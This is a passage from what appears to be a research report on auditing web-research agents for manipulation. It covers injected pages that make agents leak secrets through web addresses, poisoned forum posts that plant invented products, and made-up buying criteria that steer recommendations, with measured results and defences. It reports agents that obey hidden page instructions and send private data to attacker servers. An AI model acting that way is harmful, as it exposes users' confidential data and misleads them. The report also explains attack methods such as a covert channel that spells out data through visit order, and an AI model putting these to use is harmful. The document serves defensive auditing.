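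| New domain from page text or with no earlier source | 0.12% | 0.048 | 5% |

Real fetches aren't independent, because one page of links can lead to several new sites in a row. If the averages stayed the same, this clustering would concentrate the alarms in fewer runs.

The narrowest row suits hijacked tasks and data theft, where the agent follows an instruction on a page to go somewhere. It would miss the false story about the purifier fire if the agent found that story through an ordinary search. The auditor should therefore use the route to decide what to read first, and put the remaining new domains on a second, longer list. On that list, a page matters more if it ranked low in the search results, if the plan gave no reason to visit that kind of site, or if it is the only source for something in the answer.

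Finally, the reviewer reads the stored copy of the page and the next few steps of the run. They look for text addressed to an AI system and for claims that the answer repeats, and check whether the agent's searches or tentative conclusion changed afterwards. Reading only one further step may not be enough. Wang and colleagues found that leaked multiple-choice answers initially misled the agent because the website listed the options in a different order, but the agent corrected itself one or two steps later.

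### Addresses that carry data out

Requesting a web address can send data to a server as well as retrieve a page. Rall, Bauer and colleagues (2025), in *Exploiting Web Search Tools of AI Agents for Data Exfiltration*, tested this with an agent that had a web tool and access to a company's internal documents, including a secret about a fictional Project Alpha. A user asked the agent to summarize a blog post. The post contained hidden instructions to look up the secret and request an address on the attacker's server with the secret in its query string, the part after the question mark.

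The team tried many wordings and disguises of the same instruction, once each per model, with no defence beyond the model's own training. Grok 4 sent the secret in 72.4% of the attempts, Inception's Mercury in 29.1%, Claude 3 Haiku in 6.0%, and GPT-5 nano in none. Model size did not reliably predict compliance. The 70-billion-parameter version of Hermes 4 complied 6.0% of the time and the 405-billion version 0.1%. The models are now old, and the researchers sent the agent directly to the malicious page, whereas a real attacker would first have to get the page into the search results.

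This kind of theft leaves a distinctive trace in a complete log. The attacker's domain appears in the text of a page the agent read, but the full address first appears in the agent's request, because the agent filled in part of it. The auditor therefore needs to check both against the earlier log, since a domain match alone would miss that the agent changed the address, and a search for the full address alone would miss where the domain came from. The auditor should also search outgoing addresses and search queries for private names and figures from the conversation. This search has to cover encoded forms and combine requests to the same domain, since an attacker can split a secret into pieces.

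Private information in a web address isn't proof of an attack. An OpenAI help page gives the example of a link that passes the user's home city, London, to a car search service. The user's task explains that detail, but it wouldn't explain why a request to a purifier review site contained the school's confidential budget.

OpenAI's check against its index of public addresses automates part of this work. If an address isn't in the index, the system tells the agent to try another site or warns the user that the link may contain information from the conversation. Some addresses are missing for innocent reasons, since websites can ask OpenAI not to catalogue them. Every link to such a site then requires confirmation. OpenAI claims only that the check protects against quiet leaks through the address itself, so a page that passes may still contain false information or an injection.

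An agent could still leak data by visiting public addresses that carry no data themselves. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, a post on a security researcher's blog, describes how an attacker could assign a letter to each of several fixed addresses and have the agent visit them in an order that spells out the data. The post suggests storing responses for a few minutes or refusing repeat visits within a session, which would limit the attack but not prevent it. In a log, the attack would look like quick, repeated visits to a small group of pages with little relevance to the question.

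An outside auditor can't query OpenAI's index but can search a downloaded copy of Common Crawl's index for the address. No archive is complete, so a missing address is only a reason to look more closely. Pasting a suspicious address into a public scanning service is a bad idea, because the service may publish the address with the stolen data in it. *The Silent Spill* (2026), a study of public address collections, traced 63.5% of the potential leaks it found to one such service, URLScan.io, where people had often submitted private session addresses to check whether the links were safe.

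### Limiting the sites an agent may touch

The simplest way to avoid unexpected domains is an allow-list, which names the only sites the agent may use. The software around the model has to enforce it, as the proxy did in the tests by Sonthalia and colleagues, because agents may not follow a rule in the prompt. *Wiki Live Challenge* (2026), a benchmark that compares agents' articles with expert-level Wikipedia articles, prohibited the use of Wikipedia in its instructions, but some agents read it anyway.

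*Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes how Google's Chrome browser restricts its built-in agent to certain origins. An origin is the combination of protocol, full host name and port, so shop.example.com and blog.example.com are different origins even though they share a registrable domain. For each task, the browser keeps a set of read-only origins, whose pages the agent may read, and a set of read-writable origins, where it may also click and type. If a page contains a frame from an origin outside both sets, such as an advertisement, the model never receives the frame's content.

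The model that plans the task can propose a new origin but can't add it. A separate gating function decides whether the origin is relevant to the user's task, and it receives no web content, so an injection can't reach it directly. The browser applies the same check when a page itself starts a navigation to another origin. A fixed rule, much like OpenAI's check, limits the addresses the model writes to known public ones.

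The simpler first version tracked only the read-writable set. That limits where a hijacked agent can act, but a research agent mostly reads, so this version would do little to stop a false page from changing its conclusion. The full design would help more, and a saved record of the gate's decisions would give an auditor a list of new origins with the reason for each. Any such limit is still hard to set for open-ended research, because the administrator can't say in advance which small laboratory has tested the right purifier, and the task alone doesn't give the gate enough information to identify it.

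Both the reference window and the allow-list also miss any text planted on a site that the agent visits often. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026) found that 54% to 71% of the pages that three research systems retrieved from sites where ordinary visitors can write were on Reddit, depending on the system.

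## When the domain is familiar: edited forum pages in research reports

A forum thread about classroom purifiers might appear in an agent's search results for a year before someone adds a comment praising a brand that doesn't exist. Three researchers at Cornell Tech tested this kind of attack, which they call Web Agent Retrieval Poisoning (WARP), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*. The planted text reads like an ordinary recommendation and contains no instructions for an AI system.

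### One sentence added to a real search result

The test used 176 questions on 11 topics, such as cancelling an Xfinity internet contract, choosing a cryptocurrency and finding Mexican food near Austin. The team started with 16 questions and had GPT-5.1 reword each one ten times. Three open research agents (STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink) then answered all 176 using Google search results and GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024.

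The researchers placed software between each agent and the search service, and posted nothing online. Whenever the results included a chosen page, the software added about 13 words to the end of that page's snippet, promoting an invented product or business, such as a restaurant called Sol Azteca. If the search didn't return the page, the results were unchanged. The main test used snippets because Reddit blocks the simple page requests that these agents make.

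To measure how widely an edit to one page could spread, the team defined the page's recurrence:

ρ_A(u; Q) = (1/|Q|) · Σ_{q∈Q} 1[u ∈ R_A(q)].

Q is the set of questions on a topic, and R_A(q) is the set of pages that agent A's searches return for question q. The term 1[…] equals 1 if page u is in that set and 0 otherwise. Recurrence is therefore the share of the topic's questions for which the agent's searches return the page. OmniThink's searches returned the same YouTube video for all 11 questions comparing two vacuum cleaners, so that video has a recurrence of 1.

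Eight platforms with user-generated content, including Reddit, YouTube and Wikipedia, accounted for 16.7% of the addresses Co-STORM retrieved, 18.7% of STORM's and 23.4% of OmniThink's. The true share of user-generated content is probably higher for each, because the list leaves out other sites that visitors can write on, such as Xfinity's customer forum and Yelp, both cited in the paper's example reports.

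Many of these pages appeared for more than one question on the same topic. STORM had 163 such pages, Co-STORM 54 and OmniThink 40. The numbers varied greatly by topic. STORM had 48 for Xfinity cancellations but only one for weight-loss supplements.

### How often the invented product reached the report

The team then edited the most frequently retrieved user-generated page for each agent and topic.

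| Result of editing one page per topic | Co-STORM | STORM | OmniThink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent received the planted text (exposure) | 60.6% | 76.2% | 57.4% |
| Report cited the edited page | 60.6% | 55.2% | 34.4% |
| Report named the invented product | 30.7% | 37.1% | 21.7% |
| Report named the product, counting exposed runs only | 50.6% | 48.6% | 37.8% |

According to the paper's abstract, 38% to 51% of reports cite the planted text. That range matches the bottom row of the table, which gives the share of exposed runs whose reports name the product. Across all the runs in the table, 22% to 37% of reports named it. Even these figures may be slightly high for the full set of questions. The exposure rates for Co-STORM and STORM don't correspond to any whole number out of 176, so the team probably left out some questions, perhaps those on supplements, where there was almost no exposure.

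Co-STORM cited the edited page whenever it received it, because every retrieved snippet goes into the agent's store of notes. Only about half of those reports named the product, so an auditor who treated each citation as a successful manipulation would count about twice as many as there were.

The topic also affected the results. Among exposed runs, an invented roadside assistance company appeared in 45% to 100% of reports, depending on the agent, but an invented cryptocurrency appeared in at most 30%. The team suspects that language models are warier of unknown cryptocurrencies.

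Longer pages gave only limited protection. In another test, the team edited three pages per topic, and the agents received whole Reddit threads with about 130 planted words at the end. The planted words made up 0.5% to 3.9% of the retrieved text, but 30% to 53% of exposed reports still named the product.

Models newer than GPT-4o-mini have the same weakness. In *One Polluted Page Is Enough*, Luo and Chen (2026) gave 12 models ten saved search results for each of 225 shopping questions. In the top three results, they replaced the main real brand with an invented one. Gemini 3 Flash recommended the invented brand in 13.3% of cases, Claude Opus 4.7 in 47.6%, and the most vulnerable model in 73.8%. Replacing a brand is a stronger attack than adding a comment, because all the page's praise for the real brand then applies to the invented one. The attack was weaker on average when Luo and Chen inserted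 a promotional paragraph and left the real brands in place. The models didn't run their own searches, so the test covers only what happens after they receive the edited pages.

### Why the usual checks miss the edit

A domain novelty check finds nothing here because Reddit is in every reference window. The attacker chose the page because agents already retrieve it, so checking full addresses doesn't help either. Someone who wants an agent to cite their text has good reason to avoid unfamiliar sites. Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, posted test articles on real websites and checked whether AI search products cited them. Articles on platforms that the products often cited appeared in answers sooner than matching articles elsewhere. Posts on a self-hosted WordPress blog went uncited for a week, even after the team had published 40 of them.

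Page classifiers screen for instructions to a machine, so the Cornell team tried a different text-based check, perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts text. Ordinary fluent prose scores low. Some attacks on search systems use computer-optimised strings of words that look like gibberish, and a filter can catch these by discarding text with high perplexity.

The team tested three detectors on 300 snippets that contained planted text and 300 clean ones of similar length. They report the AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a randomly chosen planted snippet as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. The best detector reached 0.675.

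Even the AUROC of 0.675 seems to require treating fluent text as suspicious, which reverses the usual rule. The planted snippets were more fluent than the clean ones, with an average score of 3.29 against 3.51, so a filter that discards high-perplexity text would remove mostly real users' comments. The usual rule would then have an AUROC of 0.325, which is worse than guessing.

The reversed rule wouldn't help an auditor much either. Clean snippets vary more in fluency than planted ones (standard deviations of 0.45 and 0.28), and many real comments are very fluent. If both sets of scores follow a bell curve, a threshold that flags 10% of clean snippets catches only about 10% of planted ones, and one that catches about half of the planted snippets flags roughly 30% of the clean ones. GPT-4o-mini wrote the planted text, so a planted comment written by a person might be even harder to detect.

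Removing all user-generated content stops attacks through the removed pages. The team blocked all eight platforms for Co-STORM, the only agent on which they tried this, and had another language model grade the reports from 1 to 5. The average grade fell only from 4.30 to 4.26.

Blocking lowered the reports' grades by only 0.04, but the researchers doubt the measure. They think the grades mainly reflect how well the underlying model writes, and so would hardly change if a report lost useful first-hand advice. The agent also didn't search for replacements, and its average number of sources fell from 12.5 to 10.2. The researchers state in the abstract that blocking degrades report quality, but a small drop on a measure they distrust is weak evidence that blocking does harm or that it is harmless. Someone would need to check whether the reports still answer questions that depend on users' experience,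 such as how loud a purifier is in a real classroom.

### Comparing whole reports

An auditor might also look for manipulation by comparing a report with a clean one. The Cornell team did this for every attack in which the report named the invented product. They used a model to turn each report into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and scored how closely the two embeddings pointed in the same direction, with 1 being an exact match.

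| Average embedding similarity | Co-STORM | STORM | OmniThink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulated report and clean report on the same question | 0.857 | 0.889 | 0.858 |
| Two clean reports on the same topic | 0.723 | 0.796 | 0.758 |

The manipulated reports resembled their clean counterparts more than clean reports on the same topic resembled each other. The team concluded that checks based on similarity or style don't work.

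The comparison can't support a conclusion that broad, because the two rows differ in more than manipulation. The top row compares reports on the same question, while the bottom row compares reports on different questions. The Xfinity topic, for example, includes questions about cancelling a contract and about finding the customer service number. Reports on those two questions should differ even if the agent always answers the same question the same way. The paper calls the bottom row a conservative lower bound on expected similarity.

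The missing baseline is the similarity between two clean runs of the same question. A score of 0.86 would stand out if those runs typically scored 0.95, but not if they typically scored 0.86.

Measuring similarity across the whole report also hides the attack. Co-STORM's clean reports averaged 547 words, so a 17-word sentence about Sol Azteca would make up about 3% of the text and have little effect on the score, even though it may be what sends the user to the restaurant.

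A fairer test would run each question several times without planted text and set some of those clean runs aside. It would then flag any product that a report recommends but that never appeared in the remaining clean runs. Applying this rule to the attacked runs would give a detection rate, and applying it to the clean runs set aside would give a false-positive rate.

The false-positive rate could be high, because reports can vary widely between runs of the same prompt. In *Self-Consistency of Entity Sets and Citations in a Deep Research System*, Pykälä and Kaski (2026) gave Google's research agent the same cybersecurity prompt ten times and extracted the names in each report, including companies, products and hacking groups. They measured overlap by dividing the number of names that two reports shared by the number that appeared in either. The median was 0.12, so two reports with the typical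 162 names each would share about 35. Overlap was close to zero for security products, and every additional run added new names. They tested one product with one broad prompt, and a narrower question might give more consistent results.

Shorter lists of recommendations vary too. Search Engine Journal's *AI Recommendations Change With Nearly Every Query* describes an experiment in which the marketing research firm SparkToro repeated prompts 2,961 times in total. ChatGPT and Google's AI search had less than a 1 in 100 chance of giving the same list of brands twice. How often a brand appeared across many runs was more stable than its position on the list.

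More clean runs reduce this problem. If each clean run independently has probability p of including an honest product, the chance that the product is missing from all k runs is (1 − p)^k. For a product that appears in 10% of runs, that chance is 59% with five runs and 12% with twenty.

The auditor can narrow the search further by counting how many separate sites in the log mention each new product. In the single-page WARP test, the invented name came from one page. An honest recommendation may also rest on one page, so the auditor should use this count to decide which products to investigate first, not to remove any automatically. Luo and Chen tried two filters that required some form of consensus before accepting a recommendation, and these suppressed 52% to 79% of legitimate ones.

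Invented products also make the test easier than many real cases. In the WARP experiments, an invented name never appeared in a report without exposure. A company that plants praise for its existing purifier may only move it from fifth place to first, which a check for new names would miss. For real products, the test should compare how often each one appears and how high it ranks with and without the planted text.

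### Watching the pages an agent relies on

The attacker uses recurrence to choose a page, but an auditor with the agent's logs can calculate it more accurately. The auditor groups past runs by topic, calculates the recurrence of every page the searches returned, and selects the pages that ordinary visitors can edit. The auditor then saves copies of these pages and checks for later changes.

This watch list can be short and still limit the damage. If it contains every editable page with a recurrence of at least τ, an edit to one unlisted page can reach only a share of the topic's questions smaller than τ, and edits to k unlisted pages can reach only a share smaller than kτ. STORM's 163 recurring pages would make a list of about 15 per topic. In a topic with 11 questions, each unlisted page appeared for at most one question, or 9%.

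The limit holds only while search results stay similar to those in the reference window. *DR Tulu* (2025), a paper on training research agents, found that the same query returned noticeably different results when repeated after a short interval, and the results differed more after a week. The auditor therefore has to recalculate the list regularly.

A watch list also suits narrow questions better than broad ones. In the WARP study, the team at Cornell asked about specific products and services, where a few forum threads often cover the subject. In clean reports, Gemini Deep Research cited 102 user-generated pages for two or more questions on the same topic. But when Pykälä and Kaski repeated their broad cybersecurity prompt, two reports shared only about 1% of their cited addresses.

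Each agent also needs its own list. In the Cornell team's count, user-generated pages made up 12.1% of Gemini Deep Research's citations but only 0.4% of OpenAI Deep Research's. *Answer Bubbles* (2026) found that Google's AI Overviews cited Wikipedia for 28% of queries and OpenAI's Search GPT for 49%. Both comparisons count citations, which understate exposure.

When a listed page changes, the auditor compares the old and new copies and reads the additions. A busy thread changes many times a day, so the auditor should start with additions that contain a product name or a link, especially if a later answer repeats the name. The auditor can also prioritize pages by search position. In Luo and Chen's mostly Chinese search results, user-generated pages held the top position for 52.4% of questions, although they made up only 23.2% of all results. One altered page also did far more harm in that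 position, where it fooled the two most vulnerable models in 27% of cases. In lower positions, the average rate across six models was between 1% and 4%.

Saved copies of a post can reveal edits made after it gained attention. 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search* describes a suspected case on r/biohackers, a Reddit forum about supplements and experimental drugs. A user asked for advice about cholesterol and posted screenshots from a dose-tracking app. After others had commented, the user edited the post to add a link to the app. A moderator, who believes the app's makers were behind the post, later deleted the thread. A copy from the first day would not include the link, and anyone visiting after the deletion would not find the post.

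News from moderators can also help an auditor decide which topics to watch. The r/biohackers moderators banned new posts about peptides and hormone replacement therapy because companies were using the forum to influence AI search, according to 404 Media's *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search*.

How often to save the pages depends on how fast new text reaches an agent. Liu and colleagues invented a concept and published posts about it, and eight of ten AI search products cited the posts within seven days, with delays ranging from 24 hours to more than five days. Few other pages could compete on an invented concept, so text on a widely covered subject might take longer. But when the team paid a marketing company $14 to publish posts on another invented topic, one product cited one of them within an hour. Daily copies could therefore miss the start of a manipulation,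 but the page copies in the agent's own log would show it.

A list of existing threads would also leave out the paid posts, because they were new pages. The auditor can find some posts like these by watching whole communities that the agent often uses, such as a particular subreddit, for new posts as well as edits.

### Testing agents confined to approved sites

If an agent can only visit sites on an allow-list, a tester can't send it to an attack page on another site without relaxing the restriction they want to test. *IPI-proxy* (Chen, Toyoda and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source tool that avoids this problem. The agent's web traffic passes through a proxy, which fetches the real page from an approved site, inserts test text into the copy and gives it to the agent. Neither the site nor the agent's restrictions change.

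The tool includes 820 attack texts from six published benchmarks. The tester can choose among three ways of embedding the text and six positions on the page, which gives up to 14,760 combinations per page. A separate server records any request the planted text causes the agent to send to it. The paper describes the design but gives no results for any agent, so for now the tool is useful as a test companies can run on their own systems.

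Because the tester knows which runs contained planted text, they can also use these runs to measure how many manipulations an audit catches. The supplied texts come from prompt-injection benchmarks, so testing edited forum pages requires additional texts that make false product claims. The tracking server won't register a changed recommendation, so the tester has to look for it in the answer.

The proxy currently changes only HTML pages. It would need an extension to alter search results that arrive as structured data, which is how many agents receive forum snippets. It also can't change pages that a provider fetches on its own servers, the same obstacle that kept the Cornell team from attacking the commercial agents. If a watch list saves its copies directly from the website, they won't contain the planted text, so the watch list also has to fetch pages through the proxy during the test.

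## Checking the agent's queries: the invented-metric experiment

The follow-up queries in a log show which ideas the agent picked up while browsing. If a purifier run includes searches for a term the administrator never used, an auditor can ask where the term came from. This check doesn't require a list of bad sites or a judgement about a page's wording, so it might find planted content that the domain and page checks miss.

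Luo and colleagues tested query checking against an attack they call agenda seeding. The attacker plants pages that introduce a made-up buying criterion on which the attacker's product leads, and the agent then searches for that criterion. The pages don't give the agent orders or call a product the best.

### Twenty product categories and a false criterion

The experiment ran offline, which let the team decide the right answer in advance. For each of 20 real product categories, such as robot vacuums and electric cargo bikes, they invented five products with scores on four ordinary buying criteria. Because the brands don't exist, the models couldn't answer from memory. One product led on three of the four criteria and was the correct recommendation. The attacker's product, called the target, ranked third.

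A language model turned these scores into 18 honest pages per category, including reviews, forum threads, buying guides and news articles. All 360 pages went into one index, and a keyword search engine returned four of them per query. In a second, sparse version of the corpus, the category in question kept only six honest pages, to simulate a topic few people had written about.

Each attack added three pages on three new domains. For portable power stations, the false criterion was the "Transient Load Stability Index". One planted page was a buying guide that didn't mention the target product. It agreed with the mainstream recommendations but presented the index as an important measure that most reviewers overlook. The other two pages, a laboratory report and a technical explainer, gave the target a large lead on the index. For comparison, the team tried two more familiar attacks with the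 same number of pages. One praised the target as the best product overall, and the other added a sentence to that praise telling AI assistants to rank the target first.

The agent started with three queries. It then took notes on each source, listed open questions and wrote two or three follow-up queries. It repeated this step once, then wrote a report with a ranking and a top pick. The team ran the agent 3,520 times in total on three models (Qwen3.8-Flash, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Kimi-K3), including runs that tested defences.

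They also paired each attacked run with a clean one. Both runs used the same model outputs until a planted page first appeared in the search results, so the runs were identical up to that point. This removes much of the random variation that makes two ordinary runs on the same question hard to compare.

### What the agents searched for and recommended

The table pools the three models, with 100 runs behind each percentage.

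| Planted pages | Dense corpus: target on top | Dense corpus: correct product on top | Sparse corpus: target on top | Sparse corpus: correct product on top |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Praise for the target | 0% | 98% | 6% | 93% |
| Praise plus an instruction | 5% | 94% | 1% | 98% |
| False criterion | 16% | 80% | 28% | 64% |

Direct praise had little effect, even though the agents read the praising pages in every run and cited them in nearly every run. Most other sources contradicted the praise, and the models' answers matched the majority. The false criterion went uncontradicted because no honest page mentioned it.

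The difference between praise and the false criterion is unlikely to be chance. Praise moved the target to the top in six of the 100 sparse pairs and never had the opposite effect. If changes in either direction were equally likely, the probability of all six going the same way would be 2 × (1/2)⁶ ≈ 0.03. For the false criterion, the corresponding probability was below 0.0001 on both corpora. These calculations treat the pairs as independent, but each set of 100 reuses the same 20 groups of planted pages, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than it appears.

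The agent mentioned the false metric in at least one follow-up query in 72% of attacked runs on the dense corpus and 88% on the sparse one, compared with none of the clean runs. Across both corpora, 80% of attacked runs contained such a query but only 22% ended with the target ranked first, so an auditor who took every such query as proof of a changed conclusion would usually be wrong.

A mention of the metric in the report is no better evidence. DeepSeek mentioned it in every report but ranked the target first or second in only 7.5% of runs, compared with 48.8% for Qwen. Both models treated the metric as real, but it rarely determined DeepSeek's ranking.

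The success rates don't apply to the live web. Three planted pages made up a seventh of the pages on a topic in the dense corpus and a third in the sparse one, and a simple keyword search ranked them, not a commercial engine. The team also switched off the models' thinking mode, in which a model reasons at length before it answers. With thinking on, an agent might question where the criterion came from, or it might research the criterion even more thoroughly. The team didn't test any commercial research products. Luo and colleagues claim only that the attack is feasible and that some defences fail against it.

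### How far a query strays from the question

One way to automate the reading of queries is to measure how closely each one relates to the root question. The team converted both into embeddings, the lists of numbers that the Cornell team used to compare whole reports, and calculated their cosine similarity:

similarity(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖).

Here a is the embedding of the root question and b is the embedding of the follow-up query. The numerator multiplies the two embeddings entry by entry and adds up the products, and dividing by the denominator removes the effect of their vector lengths. The highest score is 1, and a score near 0 means the texts have little in common.

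The team then discarded every follow-up query that scored below the 10th percentile of scores in clean runs. This threshold should keep about 90% of normal queries.

Queries that named the false metric had a median similarity of 0.42, against 0.60 for follow-up queries in clean runs. But the two groups overlap heavily, and the threshold dropped only 39.2% of the metric queries, along with 9.1% of the normal ones. Raising the threshold would drop more of both, and at 0.60 it would drop half of the normal queries.

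The overlap makes sense because a search for the stability index of a portable power station is still a search about portable power stations. An honest query can be less similar to the root question, like the one about ozone in the purifier example, which shares few words with it. Cosine similarity measures whether a query is on topic, but the auditor wants to know where the idea for the query came from.

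The false alarms add up over a run. If a clean run has five follow-up queries and each has a 9.1% chance of falling below the threshold, independently of the others, the chance of at least one alarm is

1 − 0.909⁵ ≈ 0.38.

The agent in this experiment wrote four to six follow-up queries per run, so the check would raise a false alarm in 32% to 44% of clean runs. If one of five queries in an attacked run names the metric and the other four are ordinary, the chance of an alarm is 1 − 0.608 × 0.909⁴ ≈ 0.58, though some of these alarms would point to an ordinary query. The chance for a clean run with five queries is 38%, and the difference is too small for an automatic verdict. As with new domains, clustering would concentrate the false alarms in fewer clean runs.

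The scores are more useful for deciding what to read first. A reviewer can read a run's queries from least to most similar, or compare them with the usual mix of queries in many earlier runs.

### Why dropping the queries changed nothing

Luo and colleagues compared the threshold with three other defences. The next table covers only Qwen and DeepSeek and pools both corpora, so its first row differs from the results above. Each percentage is based on 160 runs.

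| Defence | No attack: correct product on top | False criterion: target on top | False criterion: correct product on top | False criterion: a query named the metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 20.0% | 73.1% | 75.6% |
| Injection detection | 100% | 20.0% | 73.1% | 75.6% |
| Dropping dissimilar queries | 100% | 20.0% | 75.0% | 54.4% |
| Verification prompting | 86.2% | 8.8% | 66.2% | 56.9% |
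| Provenance tagging | 100% | 15.0% | 78.1% | 74.4% |

The page detector found no instructions in the seeding pages, so it changed nothing, while the number of tokens (the units of text a model processes) used per run rose by about 69%. The query threshold stopped some searches for the metric, but the target ranked first just as often as before.

One reason is that most of the metric queries scored above the threshold and went ahead. The other is that the agent had often read the planted pages already. On the dense corpus, it first found the laboratory report or the explainer through its opening queries in 40% of runs and through follow-up queries in 53%. On the sparse corpus, its opening queries found one of them in 82% of runs. The agent wrote its opening queries before it had read anything, so they were normal, and no check on follow-up queries could have kept out the pages they found.

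Results from a version of the agent with no follow-up queries support the same conclusion. On the dense corpus, the target's share of top picks fell from 12.5% to 6.2% for Qwen and DeepSeek, but not to zero. The experiment is too small to show that the fall is real.

With the threshold in place, fewer logs contained a search for the metric, although the attack changed just as many recommendations. If the software discards dissimilar queries without recording them, it removes evidence of the attack without preventing the damage. The log should therefore include queries that the agent proposed but never ran. A log without strange queries still doesn't show that the run was clean, because the agent may have had everything it needed after the first round.

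### Asking the agent to verify

Verification prompting had the largest effect. The team told the agent to cross-check its sources, to distrust metrics and rankings found only in a few sources or in promotional ones, and to base conclusions on claims that several independent sources support. The target's share of top picks fell from 20.0% to 8.8%. In a separate test of Kimi, with 20 runs on the dense corpus, it fell from 30% to zero.

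But the prompt also made the agent less useful. Without an attack, the agent had always named the correct product, but with the prompt it did so in only 86.2% of runs (76.2% with DeepSeek). Of the 22 clean runs that lost the correct answer, 20 ended with no top pick. Under attack, 22.5% of runs ended that way, and the agent ranked the correct product first less often than with no defence. The prompt mostly replaced wrong answers with no answer, which may still be a good trade if a wrong purchase is worse than a delay. An auditor also can't treat an indecisive report as a sign of tampering, because clean runs with this prompt produce such reports too.

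### Tracing a term to the site that introduced it

Provenance tagging, the team's own proposal, addresses the auditor's question more directly. The software checks each follow-up query for a named concept (an acronym or a capitalised phrase of several words). If only one site in the pages read so far has used that name, the software tags the query as prompted by a single source. It then labels the pages first found through that query and instructs the agent not to let claims or criteria supported only by those pages decide the conclusion.

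The reasoning behind the rule is sound. Anyone who searches for an invented index will find pages that mention it, so those pages don't independently confirm that the index matters.

With tagging, the agent still chose the correct product in every clean run. Under attack, tagging prevented eight wins for the target and caused none, which lowered the target's share from 20.0% to 15.0%. The effect was small because only 21.2% of attacked runs triggered a tag. The attacker had pages on three domains, and if the opening queries returned two of them, two sites had already used the term, so no tag was triggered. This happened in the power-station run that the paper describes in detail, where the agent read both the buying guide and the explainer in the first round. When the team replaced the explainer with a second buying guide on another domain, tagging lowered the target's share only from 18.8%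 to 17.5%.

The rule would probably raise more false alarms on real pages. The team reports a false tagging rate of 3.8%, but all their honest pages describe the same four criteria, so the agent met unfamiliar terms far less often than it would in real product research. An agent that first reads about "clean air delivery rate", a genuine measure of purifiers, on one manufacturer's site and then searches for it would trigger the same tag. The rule would also miss a false criterion written in ordinary lower-case words.

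A human auditor can apply the idea more thoroughly after the run. The auditor can check where each new term first appeared in the log and how many sites had used it before the agent searched for it, then look beyond the log, which the tagging software didn't do. A genuine measure usually has a history of standards documents, old reviews and unconnected critics. An index mentioned on three sites is still suspicious if it appears nowhere else and all three were registered last month. Luo and colleagues suggest similar evidence for future defences, including links between publishers, the edit history of pages and the date a concept first appeared.

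### Reminding the agent of the question

The poor result Luo's team got for the query threshold seems to conflict with an earlier one. *FORGE* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduced a defence called root query anchoring and found that it roughly halved the damage from planted articles. Luo's team present their threshold as a version of this defence, but the two work differently. Root query anchoring puts the root question back into the prompt whenever the agent plans subtasks or proposes follow-up questions. It doesn't measure similarity or discard queries.

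They tested it on gpt-researcher, an open research agent, with five planted articles per question that together argued for a false narrative. To measure the damage, they extracted 30 claims from each report and calculated

score = Σ infected(c) · w(c) / Σ w(c),

where both sums run over the 30 claims. The value of infected(c) is 1 if a judge model matches claim c to the planted articles and 0 otherwise. The weight w(c) ranges from 4 for a plain factual claim to 8 for one that frames how the reader sees the whole topic. The score is thus the weighted share of the report that repeats the attacker's narrative.

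With anchoring, the average score fell from 38.5% to 18.3%, and the reports scored higher on a separate measure of quality. These figures come from only ten questions, on which the attack did unusually well. Over the full set of 25, the undefended score was 26.4%. In the same test on two other agents, scores were lower but also fell, from 15.9% to 6.6% on DeerFlow and from 7.5% to 4.0% on Perplexica. Results varied widely between questions, with standard deviations about as large as the averages.

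Another experiment by Pan and colleagues shows why control over the plan can matter. They saved the list of subtasks from runs with one planted article and from runs with five, then reran the searches for each list while varying how many planted articles those searches could return.

| Subtask list taken from a run with | Searches could return one planted article | Searches could return five |
|---|---|---|
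| One planted article | 14.1% | 14.1% |
| Five planted articles | 22.8% | 29.5% |

The extra articles had no effect on the first list because its subtasks rarely led the agent to them. In this setting, a defence that keeps the subtasks on course also keeps planted material out of the report. In the experiment with the false criterion, the opening queries often found the planted pages, so changing later queries could help less.

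The two attacks also differ in whether they draw the agent away from the original question. In one of Pan's examples, a question about the state of commercial nuclear fusion led to a subtask about "sonofusion", which the planted articles presented as the winning technology. Reminding the agent of the question could bring it back from this tangent. But a buying criterion appears to serve the question of which product is best, so an agent reminded of that question might still search for it. Neither team tested reminders against a false criterion, though Pan and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker can weaken their defence by keeping planted articles close to the wording of the root question.

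Some support for reminders comes from Skyvern, a different kind of agent, which operates websites on a user's behalf. When *Harness Matters* (2026) removed the instruction that ties Skyvern's planning to the user's goal, the agent's defence rate at the planning stage fell from 70.73% to 54.05%.

Pan's results are also a reason for auditors to read the early queries. When the agent ran more rounds of planning and searching, the overall score hardly changed, but the planted narrative shifted from openly slanted framing to apparently factual statements. A reviewer who sees only the finished report may find nothing odd in its tone, but the log would still contain an early subtask about sonofusion.

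### Queries that leave the topic altogether

A similarity check is more likely to work when an attacker steers the agent to an unrelated subject. *KidnapRAG* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks whether Broughtonia and Laeliocattleya are both orchids. After reading a planted page, the agent searches for a famous quote by "Vraxxen Plimorio", an invented name. More planted pages keep it searching for related phrases until it gives the attacker's answer instead of one about orchids.

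The attack succeeded in 23% to 78% of cases, depending on the model and the set of questions. The four models date from 2024 and 2025, and the test assumed that search engines would index the planted pages. Simpler injections usually failed because the agent detected the conflict and searched for orchids again in its next query. Longer chains of planted pages tended to work better, up to a point. This helps an auditor because a successful attack often leaves several off-topic queries in a row.

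A similarity threshold would plausibly catch these queries, but Choi and colleagues didn't test one. These queries should be easier to catch than the power-station searches, because a quote by an invented person has nothing to do with orchids. These planted pages also contain explicit commands, which page detectors may find. Checking query similarity may therefore help most against attacks that other checks might also catch, and least against a false criterion, which page detectors also miss.

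### Private details in ordinary queries

Searching the queries for private names and figures can expose data theft, but agents also put such details into queries even when there is no attacker. In *MosaicLeaks*, Gurung, Gella and colleagues (2026) built 1,001 research tasks, most of which require an agent to move between a company's internal documents and the public web. They gave another language model only the agent's web queries, in order, and asked it what it could infer about the company.

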